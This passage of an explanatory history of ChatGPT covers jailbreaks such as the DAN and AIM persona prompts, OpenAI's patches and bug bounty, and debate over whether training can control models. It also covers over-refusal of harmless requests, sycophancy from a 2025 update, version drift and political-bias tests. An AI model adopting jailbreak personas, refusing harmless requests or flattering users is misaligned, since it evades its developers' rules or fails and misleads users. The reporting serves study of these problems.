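|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
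| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

At a threshold of 75%, the model should give the second answer and withhold the first. This addresses OpenAI's old difficulty with caution, because each prompt can state its own threshold and a developer no longer has to choose one level of hesitation for both the quiz and the medical question. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a separate test for fabrication would have little influence while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

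The mathematics of this incentive is hard to dispute, but how much the incentive matters in practice is less certain. The paper includes no experiment that trains the same model under both grading rules and compares how much each version fabricates. Its proposal also works best for questions with a single known answer. A biography may contain 30 claims of varying importance, and the paper acknowledges that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" does not capture such differences. Search helps when it finds the answer, but when it fails, the model still scores better under ordinary grading by guessing.

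The explanation also fits later models better than the first ChatGPT. Benchmark grading would have affected that model only indirectly, by influencing which version the developers kept. The trainers' rankings could have had a similar effect if they favored a confident answer over an admission of ignorance, but OpenAI has not published the rankings that would settle this. Three of the paper's four researchers worked at OpenAI, yet the paper puts most of the responsibility on benchmarks that the whole field uses. A developer can't change those benchmarks alone, but it could penalize confident errors in the rewards it uses to train its own models.

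## Jailbreaks and OpenAI's patches

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for hate speech, help with crimes and similar material, but some users wrote messages, called jailbreaks, to make it answer such requests anyway. The term comes from smartphones, whose owners "jailbreak" them to install software that the maker doesn't allow.

### The first screenshots

By the end of launch day, users had found several ways to break ChatGPT's rules and were posting screenshots on Twitter, some with what looked like instructions for making drugs or hot-wiring a car. On 4 December, the scientist Steven Piantadosi, whose main concern was racism and sexism in ChatGPT's answers, tweeted that the filters appeared to be "bypassed with simple tricks", the New Statesman reported.

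The screenshots were poor evidence of how often the model failed, because people seldom posted ordinary refusals. If 5,000 people each try once and one attempt in 50 succeeds, Twitter may show 100 successes and few of the 4,900 failures. A screenshot also doesn't show whether the instructions in it would work, and ChatGPT often made things up. OpenAI still had to take the screenshots seriously, because a single offensive answer was enough for a news story.

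### DAN and its successors

The best-known jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona that users told ChatGPT to adopt. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), DAN's creator was a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker, to avoid harassment. His December post rose to the top of Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Walker studied electrical engineering and spent about an hour and a half testing his wording, according to Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023).

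Walker told the Post that he wanted to find the limits of a tool that could write almost anything, and to show that its restrictions weren't very strict. Other users were making deliberately evil versions of the chatbot, but he meant his to be neutral. He also thought OpenAI was blocking some content it should have allowed.

| Version | Posted | Author |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | December 2022 | Walker, as "walkerspider" |
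| DAN 2.0 | 16 December 2022 | "AfSchool" |
| DAN 3.0 | 9 January 2023 | David Blunk |
| DAN 5.0 | 4 February 2023 | "SessionGloomy" |
| DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") | 7 February 2023 | Unnamed Reddit users |

Most of these dates come from Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, which credits the first version to a different Reddit user and dates it to 15 December. The two versions open with the same words, so one user may have copied the other. Walker has the better claim to the first version because several publications name him, although the Post and Getahun relied on interviews with him.

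Within days of Walker's post, some users found that his prompt no longer worked reliably. ChatGPT still took on the persona but refused certain questions, including some about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps they had found. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but a fix that soon is plausible, because its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told the Post in December that the company was updating the model weekly. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and gave each new version a number.

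The dates don't show how long each version lasted. Almost four weeks passed between 3.0 and 5.0, but SessionGloomy told Inverse that jailbreaking had gone quiet by then, and that writing a new version was partly a way to become one of DAN's creators. Version 5.0 had a more coercive tone than earlier versions, and it brought DAN from a Reddit forum to the national press.

### Whether DAN worked

As DAN, ChatGPT named the CIA as President Kennedy's killer, gave advice on torture and predicted to the minute when AI would escape human control. SessionGloomy's post included a statement endorsing violence and discrimination. OpenAI's training had held back only some of this material. The answers about the Kennedy assassination and the future were fabrications without the usual disclaimers, since the model had no hidden information about either.

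Reporters who tried DAN got mixed results. According to *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (Dirks, 2023), CNBC obtained a violent haiku and some other material that ChatGPT would normally refuse to write, but the method worked only sporadically. A reporter for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, got ChatGPT to adopt the persona, but it then refused to write the worst word it knew or reveal a government secret. The request for a secret was a poor test because the model had no access to classified information.

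In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell counted roughly twice as many Reddit comments saying the prompt failed as saying it worked. His own attempt to get help stealing candy from a gas station also failed.

These reports can all be accurate. ChatGPT picks among likely tokens with some randomness, so the same message can get different answers, and OpenAI was changing the model from week to week. People also meant different things by "worked". Someone who wanted swearing and someone who wanted help with a theft could try the same version on the same day and reach opposite conclusions.

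### The jailbreak community

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, gathered jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums on a website called Jailbreak Chat. Metz (2023) reports in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that visitors could add their own and vote on how well each worked. Albert also wrote some of the jailbreaks, and he compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a video game. In February he started a newsletter that soon had several thousand followers.

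Many of the other jailbreakers also did it for fun. SessionGloomy wanted to see whether the filters would fail and whether the post would be more popular than other DAN makers' posts. DAN 6.0's creator had a political complaint about ChatGPT's answers. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used a jailbreak to get the chatbot to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it had been reluctant to do, and it incorrectly picked Gonzaga.

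One of Albert's users sent him a jailbreak that could get GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to give instructions for making a firebomb. The DAN creators Getahun interviewed generally agreed that a chatbot should have some restrictions but thought OpenAI had gone too far. Blunk expected other developers to release similar models with no restrictions.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did. But it would warn or suspend a user who kept trying to get forbidden material, and might ban them. A user testing the model's safeguards could send the same messages as one who wanted the material.

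### How OpenAI responded

Many of the failures OpenAI's staff reviewed in the first weeks were jailbreaks. According to Heaven, the worst answers users got from ChatGPT included songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. Agarwal told him that the team added the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data.

Developers can train a model on jailbreaks paired with refusals, which teaches it to refuse those messages and, with luck, others like them. To test whether the model has learned to resist wording it has never seen, they need jailbreaks that were kept out of training, because a model that had only memorized the training jailbreaks would get a perfect score on them.

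OpenAI also used adversarial training. It had one chatbot write messages meant to make another break its rules, then added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data. A chatbot can produce attacks much faster than people can, but the training protects only against the kinds of attack that chatbot produces. Leike was "very optimistic" that the method would help a lot. He said jailbreaking could become much more difficult, though it was not clear whether it would ever go away entirely. Neither he nor Agarwal gave Heaven any figures.

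OpenAI could also block text outside the model, as it already did with its moderation classifier. A developer can change a filter without retraining the model, so filters are a quicker response to a jailbreak that has just gone viral. Vice reported that OpenAI appeared to have added filters on 7 February, the day DAN 6.0 and SAM came out, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

Some evidence suggests that these efforts had an effect. Metz found that one older jailbreak from Albert's site worked only occasionally on GPT-4, and OpenAI said GPT-4 was stricter than its earlier models. But the firebomb instructions show that users were finding new jailbreaks for GPT-4 within weeks. *Jailbroken* (2023) gives two general reasons why jailbreaks work: refusing can conflict with other things the model has learned to do, such as following instructions, and safety training covers a narrower range of text than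 the base model's training.

### The bug bounty

By early April 2023 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had shared one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and written that the company was considering a bounty program or a network of testers. On 11 April, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty run through Bugcrowd, with rewards of $200 for minor flaws and up to $20,000 for exceptional discoveries. According to SC Media, the company paid for 14 vulnerabilities on the first day, at an average of $1,287.50 each.

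OpenAI's bug bounty program did not pay for jailbreaks. Its rules put the content of the model's answers "strictly out of scope" and directed people to report such problems through a separate form, so that OpenAI's researchers could use the reports to improve the model. TechTarget quotes OpenAI's explanation that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

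The distinction between jailbreaks and ordinary software bugs is fair. If a website shows one customer another customer's data, an engineer can find the faulty code, correct it and confirm that the fix worked. A jailbreak is one of a vast number of possible wordings, and blocking it may leave similar ones working. Paying for each one would also have encouraged people to submit many small variations. Still, by excluding jailbreaks for this reason, OpenAI conceded that it had no direct way to fix them.

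Assistants still appear vulnerable to jailbreaks in 2026, judging from OpenAI (2026). It excludes jailbreaks from a new public bounty for safety flaws but describes private campaigns on narrower dangers such as biological risks.

### Whether OpenAI could control its model

In December 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that jailbreaks had shown that the leading AI companies could not control their AIs. OpenAI had made a remarkable effort to stop ChatGPT from writing offensive things, using the best methods its researchers knew, but users had got it to write them anyway. This lack of control, he wrote, should worry even people who didn't care about racist chatbots or stolen cars.

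Alexander doubted that more RLHF would solve this. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, and needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the rate at which people could find more. He guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. At that pace, cutting the rate a thousandfold would take ten halvings, or 60,000 examples, and some failures would remain. He also pointed out that ChatGPT could explain why an answer was wrong and then give it anyway, so a model intelligent enough to describe its rules would not necessarily follow them.

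In an essay republished by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus called ChatGPT's guardrails "lipstick on an amoral pig", though he granted that they worked most of the time. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told Vice that safety measures added after training are "inherently limited" when the training data itself contains toxic text. Writers for Lawfare repeatedly got ChatGPT to express hatred of Jews, and saw the relative ease of doing so as a warning about OpenAI's other rules.

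OpenAI's Agarwal admitted to Heaven that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past ChatGPT's refusals. But she and Leike said that OpenAI had known about jailbreaking before the release, and she thought it mattered that users had to go to some trouble to get a bad answer. In a February 2023 blog post quoted by Fortune (2023), OpenAI also acknowledged that its fine-tuning sometimes "falls short of our intent".

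In the launch post, OpenAI warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, which supports Leike and Agarwal's account of what they knew. The post doesn't show that OpenAI expected users to find so many jailbreaks so quickly. A detailed forecast written before the launch would help settle that, but OpenAI has not published one.

The two sides were fairly close on whether OpenAI could remove a weakness once it knew about it. Leike would not promise that jailbreaks would disappear. Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate publicity problem, perhaps to the point where only a spy agency or a few obsessives could break the model, but he objected to relying on the same approach later. OpenAI was letting failures happen and then training them away, which can't work once a single failure would be disastrous, or once a model can hide bad behavior while someone is watching.

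Leike shared at least part of this concern. In 2023 he and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes the passage as evidence that the problem is widely recognized.

Jailbreaks are good evidence that this kind of training leaves rare failures for determined people to find. They are much weaker evidence about models that hide their behavior, because a jailbroken ChatGPT did what its user asked, against its developer's wishes. OpenAI had failed to make its rules outweigh a persistent user's instructions, but nothing in the DAN episode suggests that the model had aims of its own.

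### Whether the release was a way to gather data

Alexander thought OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT to use the public as "free labor" for finding prompts that made it misbehave. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that OpenAI was treating the chatbot as "a data operation".

OpenAI's statements partly support them. The launch post asked for feedback, and Agarwal said that all the data the team was seeing would feed into a future model. Brockman wrote that "democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". Staff and outside groups had tried to break ChatGPT before the launch, so the public mainly added more attempts and more varied ones.

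But Brockman called it one reason for the launch, and Schulman and Altman had also wanted to give people access quickly. Most staff who guessed at the size of the audience expected it to be small, and the team at first picked out failures by hand, which suggests that OpenAI had not prepared for a large data-collection exercise. "Free labor" describes what OpenAI got from the jailbreakers better than it describes why the company launched ChatGPT. When OpenAI began paying people to report flaws in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks.

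## Refusals and the "As an AI language model" style

ChatGPT gave long, balanced answers full of qualifications, often ended them with a summary, and repeatedly told users that it was a language model. It also refused some harmless requests. On launch day, OpenAI listed the wordiness and repeated phrases among the model's limitations and attributed them to its training.

### What the answers looked like

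The samples in OpenAI's launch post already have this style. ChatGPT's answer about Columbus visiting in 2015 runs to about 180 words, four times the length of InstructGPT's. It lists things that might surprise him, from "For one" to "Lastly", and concludes that, "All in all", this visit would be very different from his first. In another sample, a user asks for help with a faulty program, and ChatGPT writes "it's difficult to say" three times in two messages.

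Some caution was reasonable because the user had supplied only part of the code. But ChatGPT also said that the program never closed a channel (a link that passes data between parts of a program), although the supplied code included an instruction to close it. ChatGPT hedged its answer as a whole but didn't flag that claim as uncertain.

HC3, a collection that Guo and colleagues made in ChatGPT's first weeks, offers a larger comparison. According to *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023), it pairs ChatGPT's answers with human ones for about 26,000 questions on subjects such as finance, medicine, law and psychology. Guo and colleagues found that ChatGPT typically defined the main concept, worked through the answer in order and ended with a summary. Its answers were longer than people's on average but used a smaller vocabulary. Some of the human answers came from a Reddit forum for simple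 explanations, so part of the contrast is with casual online writing.

The stock phrase "As an AI language model" also exposed people who passed off ChatGPT's writing as their own. It appeared in product reviews and published research papers, evidently because nobody had read the pasted text closely.

### Where the stock phrase came from

Leike told Heaven that the line "As a language model trained by OpenAI", an earlier form of "As an AI language model", emerged in training. He said nobody had explicitly put it in, but the raters ranked it highly. Agarwal added that the raters had begun to prefer what they considered good practice, "like not pretending to be something that you're not".

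Their account is believable, but the phrase was less accidental than it sounds. OpenAI's criteria asked the chatbot to make clear that it was an AI system, and Schulman's team had written examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked some ability. The rankings then determined the wording.

The rankings were a much worse guide to how often to use it. A trainer comparing responses to a single message can reasonably reward a reminder that the user is talking to a machine, and do the same for the next message. Someone who reads that reminder ten times in an afternoon will find it tiresome, but no single comparison captures this annoyance because it builds up over many conversations.

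### How a slight preference becomes a habit

According to the launch post, ChatGPT was too wordy because trainers preferred "longer answers that look more comprehensive" and because of over-optimization. The two causes reinforce each other. Suppose, for illustration, that two answers are equally good but the reward model has learned to score the longer one 0.4 higher. The predicted chance that a trainer would choose the longer answer is σ(0.4), or 60%, a preference mild enough that the trainer might not notice it.

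Reinforcement learning can turn it into something much stronger. The model starts writing the long answer more often because it scores better, and the drift penalty on that answer grows as it does. Training stops favoring the long answer only when the penalty has used up its advantage of 0.4. If these two answers are the only ones possible, that happens when

odds of the long answer = starting odds × e^(0.4/β)

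where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. A model that began by writing the two versions equally often would end up writing the long one 98% of the time, although trainers preferred it only 60% of the time. With β at 1 the model would choose the long answer 60% of the time and match the trainers. Real training involves countless possible answers and usually stops before this point, so the example gives the direction of the effect and not its size.

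In the conference talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. For example, users want an answer that solves their problem, but the trainers don't have that problem, so they judge which answer looks more useful. The reward model estimates their judgment, partly from the answer's length, and PPO then trains the chatbot on that estimate.

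Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a summary of the talk, reports that Schulman cited repetitive answers as one sign of over-optimization. Raters would probably reject such answers in the next batch, so repeated rounds of training could remove the fault. That should work for anything raters dislike, but it won't correct excessive length if they keep preferring longer answers, because each new round of comparisons will favor length again.

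Interconnects considered a different feedback signal based on what users do after reading an answer, such as asking for another version, closing the page or writing something angry. This would bring the feedback closer to the people the product is for. But Interconnects also warned that training can become unstable when developers make the reward more specific, because reinforcement learning is so good at exploiting it.

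### Refusing harmless requests

Refusals spread in much the same way as the stock phrase, since ChatGPT had learned both from the raters' preferences. Training a model to refuse from examples leaves it unclear exactly which other requests the model should refuse. For instance, the word "kill" can appear both in a harmless question about closing a frozen computer program and in a question about murder.

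Even a low rate of mistaken refusals matters, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It will refuse 95 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, so about two out of three refusals will be wrong.

OpenAI added what it called rule-based reward models to the training of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes these as classifiers made by giving GPT-4 a written rubric and the answer to be judged. One rubric had four categories: a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer. GPT-4 chose the category that fit, and the choice fed into the reward during reinforcement learning. The training rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering requests that OpenAI knew were safe.

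With this kind of reward, a model can't raise its score just by refusing more requests of every kind. The rubric also let OpenAI specify directly how the model should refuse, whereas in 2022 the style of refusals depended on what the raters happened to like.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The figure does not measure how often the model refused acceptable requests, and a model that refused everything would achieve a 100% reduction. The reduction is also relative, so it could represent a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%.

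### How the models changed between March and June 2023

An outside test of the March models gave a less favorable result. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put together 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and judged every response by hand. The March version of GPT-4 answered 21 of them, while GPT-3.5 answered only 2. This shows that the improvement depended on which requests were tested. It doesn't refute OpenAI's 82% figure, because the team used its own questions and may have applied different criteria.

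Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the March and June versions of each model that OpenAI offered to developers. GPT-4 became much stricter, answering 21 questions in March and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8, a change small enough to be chance. They then repeated the questions inside AIM, a jailbreak that tells the chatbot to play an amoral character. AIM had the most votes on Albert's Jailbreak Chat site. GPT-4's resistance to it improved considerably between March and June, but GPT-3.5 still answered nearly everything.

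| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions inside the AIM jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Prime numbers recognized as prime | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| "Happy" numbers counted correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Programs accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
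| Programs accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's refusals also lost most of their explanation. In one example, the March version gave a paragraph of reasons for declining, while the June version apologized and said it could not assist. The average response to a sensitive question shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. This removed the wordiness, but users with harmless requests now had less information to help them reword those requests.

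The self-identification continued after the long explanations disappeared. The team gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, and the share that GPT-4 answered dropped from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. When asked about America's future importance in the world, the March version predicted a decline, while the June version replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". That reply is defensible for a chatbot, but it didn't help a user who had asked it to pick the best option.

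GPT-3.5 kept answering almost all the poll questions, but 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness can't account for most of the difference.

In another test, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" when it responded to the sensitive questions. The March version complied 74% of the time, and the June version only 19%.

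### Whether GPT-4 had got worse

The result that drew the most attention was GPT-4's fall from 97.6% to 2.4% on a test of prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with it, and it seemed to confirm what many users had been saying for weeks. But Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering yes and zero by always answering no.

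They therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The models often listed the divisors they needed to check, then gave an answer without checking them. These results suggest that GPT-4 had little skill at arithmetic in either version, and that only its default guess had changed.

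Chen and colleagues revised their test to include composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, but by less, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If half the numbers were prime and GPT-4 did as well on those as before, it must have got about 70% of the composites right in March and nearly all of them in June. The June score is about what a model would get by answering no every time, but the March score is well above that, so the claim that all the versions were equally bad is too strong for this set of numbers.

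The two teams probably disagree because the revised test included easier composites, such as 4323, which is divisible by 3. GPT-4's reasoning was poor even on some of these. In March it divided 4323 by 3 and got exactly 1441, but wrote that there was a remainder and concluded that the number was prime.

By June, GPT-4 had clearly stopped showing its working. The prompt told it to think step by step, but its answers on the original prime numbers fell from an average of 821 characters in March to fewer than four in June, just enough for a yes or no. The same thing seems to have happened with happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy at counting happy numbers by 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June.

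Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which comes mostly from its expensive original training, from its behavior, which developers change often through fine-tuning. The programming test supports this distinction best. In June GPT-4 began to wrap its programs in the marks chat windows use to display code, and the automatic judge rejected them, so its score was only 10%. With the marks removed, its success rate had risen from 52% to 70%, which means the June version was writing better programs.

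A similar problem lowered the March version's score on a test that required searching Wikipedia. GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March and 37.8% in June. In one case, the March version found the right answer but did not put it in the format the surrounding software required, so the software returned an error. Scores on the remaining tests changed little. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and both models improved by about two points on visual puzzles.

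Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and that this explained much of the drift. Some of their tests were very strict. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June answers contained a capital letter. A person would hardly notice the capital, but a program looking for an exact match would fail every time. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated their view that GPT-4 had kept its capability and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. They had already acknowledged that this was little comfort to someone whose prompts no longer worked.

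OpenAI denied that it had degraded GPT-4 on purpose, and Zaharia confirmed that his team wasn't suggesting it had. In an update to a blog post on 20 July, quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, the company wrote that most measures had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

### Updates that outsiders had to detect

Two snapshots three months apart can't show when a model changed, so Tu and colleagues sent the same 1,000 questions to gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day, starting on 5 March 2023. They measured the share of words in each answer that also appeared in a human-written answer. This share is a poor measure of quality but a sensitive way to detect changes, because it should stay level as long as the model stays the same.

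The daily figure averaged 28.2% until 23 March, rose to 29.6% the next day and stayed there for three months, then fell to 24.6% on 28 June. Within each period it typically varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the model had changed in two steps. In Tu and colleagues' monthly tests, most scores changed little, but one reading-comprehension score fell from 58 to 48 between March and April and reached 44 by September.

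OpenAI posted short release notes for ChatGPT, but they gave little detail about changes to the model. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Even so, Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story, and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways". OpenAI let developers keep using a date-stamped version of a model, but only for a few months.

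### From trainers' preferences to users' ratings

ChatGPT's early style reflected what paid trainers liked. As OpenAI began to train on ratings from users, the style came to reflect users' tastes too, and in April 2025 an update made the model noticeably sycophantic. On OpenAI's podcast, Mayne recalled people saying that ChatGPT had told them they had an IQ of 190 or were the most handsome person in the world.

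Users' ratings are only one part of the reward, which according to Mark Chen comes from a "very complicated mix" of reward models. The wrong balance could produce flattery, as another example with invented numbers shows. A user submits a weak business plan. A reward model for quality gives an honest critique 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.7, while one that predicts users' ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The honest critique scores higher overall if users' ratings carry less than a third of the total weight. Above a third, training favors the flattering reply, even though neither reward model has changed.

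Flattery is harder to correct than wordiness because readers tend to complain about padding, which wastes their time, but have no reason to report a compliment they enjoy. Most people who used the 2025 update had not noticed the change, so their ratings would probably not have corrected it.

Turley said on the podcast that OpenAI looks at whether people come back to ChatGPT months later, rather than trying to maximize the time they spend in it. That is a better target than time spent, but people might also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. Turley put more weight on openness. OpenAI now publishes a long document describing how its models should behave, including how they should treat a user who holds a false belief. Turley said that people who dislike an answer can use the document to check whether the model followed OpenAI's rules.

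## The dispute over political bias

In ChatGPT's first months, OpenAI had published no rules on how the model should handle politics. Users who suspected it of taking sides could judge it only by its answers, and some began testing it in December 2022.

### Questionnaires and poems

The researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT political orientation tests, which place people on a scale from left to right, and its answers placed it on the left. Others soon reported the same result, he wrote in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). In The Decoder's *ChatGPT is politically left wing*, Rozado said AI systems should try not to favor some beliefs over others on "largely normative questions that cannot be adjudicated with empirical data". He also objected to a system claiming to be neutral while showing a clear bias.

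Other users compared ChatGPT's answers to paired requests. In the best-known example, ChatGPT wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but declined to write one praising Donald Trump. Conservative writers and Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI who had since left, accused the company of training left-wing views into its chatbot.

One pair of screenshots is weak evidence that ChatGPT treated Trump and Biden unequally, because chance alone could produce it. Suppose ChatGPT declined 30% of requests for a poem praising Trump and 30% of requests for one praising Biden. A user who asked once for each would have a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of getting only the Biden poem. Requesting each poem a few dozen times, in a new conversation each time, would have been a much better test.

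### A vote for the Greens

An early academic study, *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023), tested ChatGPT with voting advice applications, which are websites that compare a voter's opinions with the positions of political parties. The team gave ChatGPT the 38 statements of the German Wahl-O-Mat and the 30 of the Dutch StemWijzer, both for the 2021 elections. They also used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic scale and a social one. They then put the German statements and the Political Compass to ChatGPT five more times, once unchanged and four times with a change such as reversing the order. The paper's count of 630 statements includes these repeats, and only 130 of the statements are different.

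For the German statements, ChatGPT had to agree, disagree or answer "neutral". An answer earned a full point if it matched the party's position and half a point if only one of the two was neutral. The last column of the table shows the score of someone who answers "neutral" every time, calculated from the party positions listed in the paper.

| German party | First run | Same prompts again | Negated statements | Always neutral |
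|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 72.4% | 65.8% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Socialists | 67.1% | 63.2% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Social democrats | 64.5% | 57.9% | 64.5% | 50.0% |
| Liberals | 55.3% | 51.3% | 47.4% | 61.8% |
| Conservatives | 55.3% | 56.6% | 47.4% | 61.8% |
| Nationalists | 38.2% | 44.7% | 38.2% | 52.6% |

In the first run, ChatGPT agreed with the Greens about 20 points more than a neutral respondent would have, and with the Conservatives about 7 points less. But it opposed a general speed limit on motorways, which the Greens wanted, and agreed that only the politically persecuted should receive asylum, which they rejected. In the Netherlands it was closest to the Greens' sister party, GroenLinks. The Greens had won 14.8% of the vote and GroenLinks 5.2%.

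The Greens came first or tied for first in all six German runs, but the size of their lead varied. When the team repeated exactly the same prompts, the Greens' lead over the Conservatives fell from 17 points to 9.

### ChatGPT as Democrat and Republican

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, used the Political Compass without its scoring system. They had the model answer the 62 questions as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. To allow for randomness, they repeated this 100 times with the questions in a different order each time, and averaged the answers to each question. They then fitted the equation

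default answer = b₀ + b₁ × partisan's answer + error

across the 62 questions, with answers running from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). If the model's default answers tend to rise and fall with the imagined Democrat's, b₁ is positive. If there is no relation, it is about zero.

Motoki and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had a significant and systematic bias toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. They also had the model play radical partisans and members of various professions, and gave it politically neutral questions as a control.

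This design requires only that the Political Compass's questions divide the two parties, not that the test be a good measure of ideology. But the model being tested also generates the answers for both the Democrat and the Republican. If it misrepresents what Republicans believe, the comparison will be wrong however many times the team repeats it.

### Models that decline to answer

Narayanan and Kapoor found more basic faults. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, published in AI Snake Oil, they pointed out that Motoki and colleagues had tested text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model OpenAI released two days before ChatGPT, rather than ChatGPT itself. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, said the research used "version 3.5", which could describe either model.

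The prompt was also unusual in asking for many answers at once, as a list in which each line had the statement, the model's own choice, a Democrat's choice and a Republican's. Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that when he put the Republican before the Democrat, the model's "own" opinions matched the Republican's most of the time. A model that has just written one choice may repeat it in the next position. After a while, the model also began giving the same answer to every question. Motoki and colleagues randomized the order of the questions, but that cannot remove an effect caused by the order of the Democrat and the Republican.

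Narayanan and Kapoor then put the 62 questions to ChatGPT in a more ordinary way. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only 5 directly. On the rest, it said it had no personal opinions but offered a view anyway. GPT-3.5, which most people used because it was free, declined 33 and answered 24 directly. When the researchers required a multiple-choice answer, both models gave one about 80% of the time.

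These refusals weaken the claim that ChatGPT pushed its political views on users in August 2023. They are weaker evidence about December 2022, when Hartmann and colleagues ran their tests, because OpenAI kept updating its models and GPT-4, at least, had become much less likely to give opinions by June 2023.

### How much the wording matters

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined these tests most fully. It found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass to language models. Ten of them forced the model to choose one of the four options, none of which is neutral. None of the 12 papers had conclusively shown that its result would hold if the wording changed.

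The team first gave ten models the four options without instructing them to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the fourth gave one. In a sample of 100 unusable answers from all ten models, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals. Most of these answers would be reasonable replies to a user, but the test cannot score them.

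The team then applied increasing pressure, ending with a prompt in which the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die unless the model chose an answer. When forced, GPT-3.5 gave usable answers to at least 80% of the statements, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that GPT-4 chose an answer much more often. The results may differ because the two teams used different prompts and probably different versions of GPT-4.

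Small changes in wording also changed the scores. When asked how it "perceives" the statements, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale, where negative numbers mean left, and −1.9 on the social scale, where they mean libertarian. When asked to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. These two results are farther apart than Biden and Trump on the test makers' chart for 2020. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory responses to 23 of the 62 statements.

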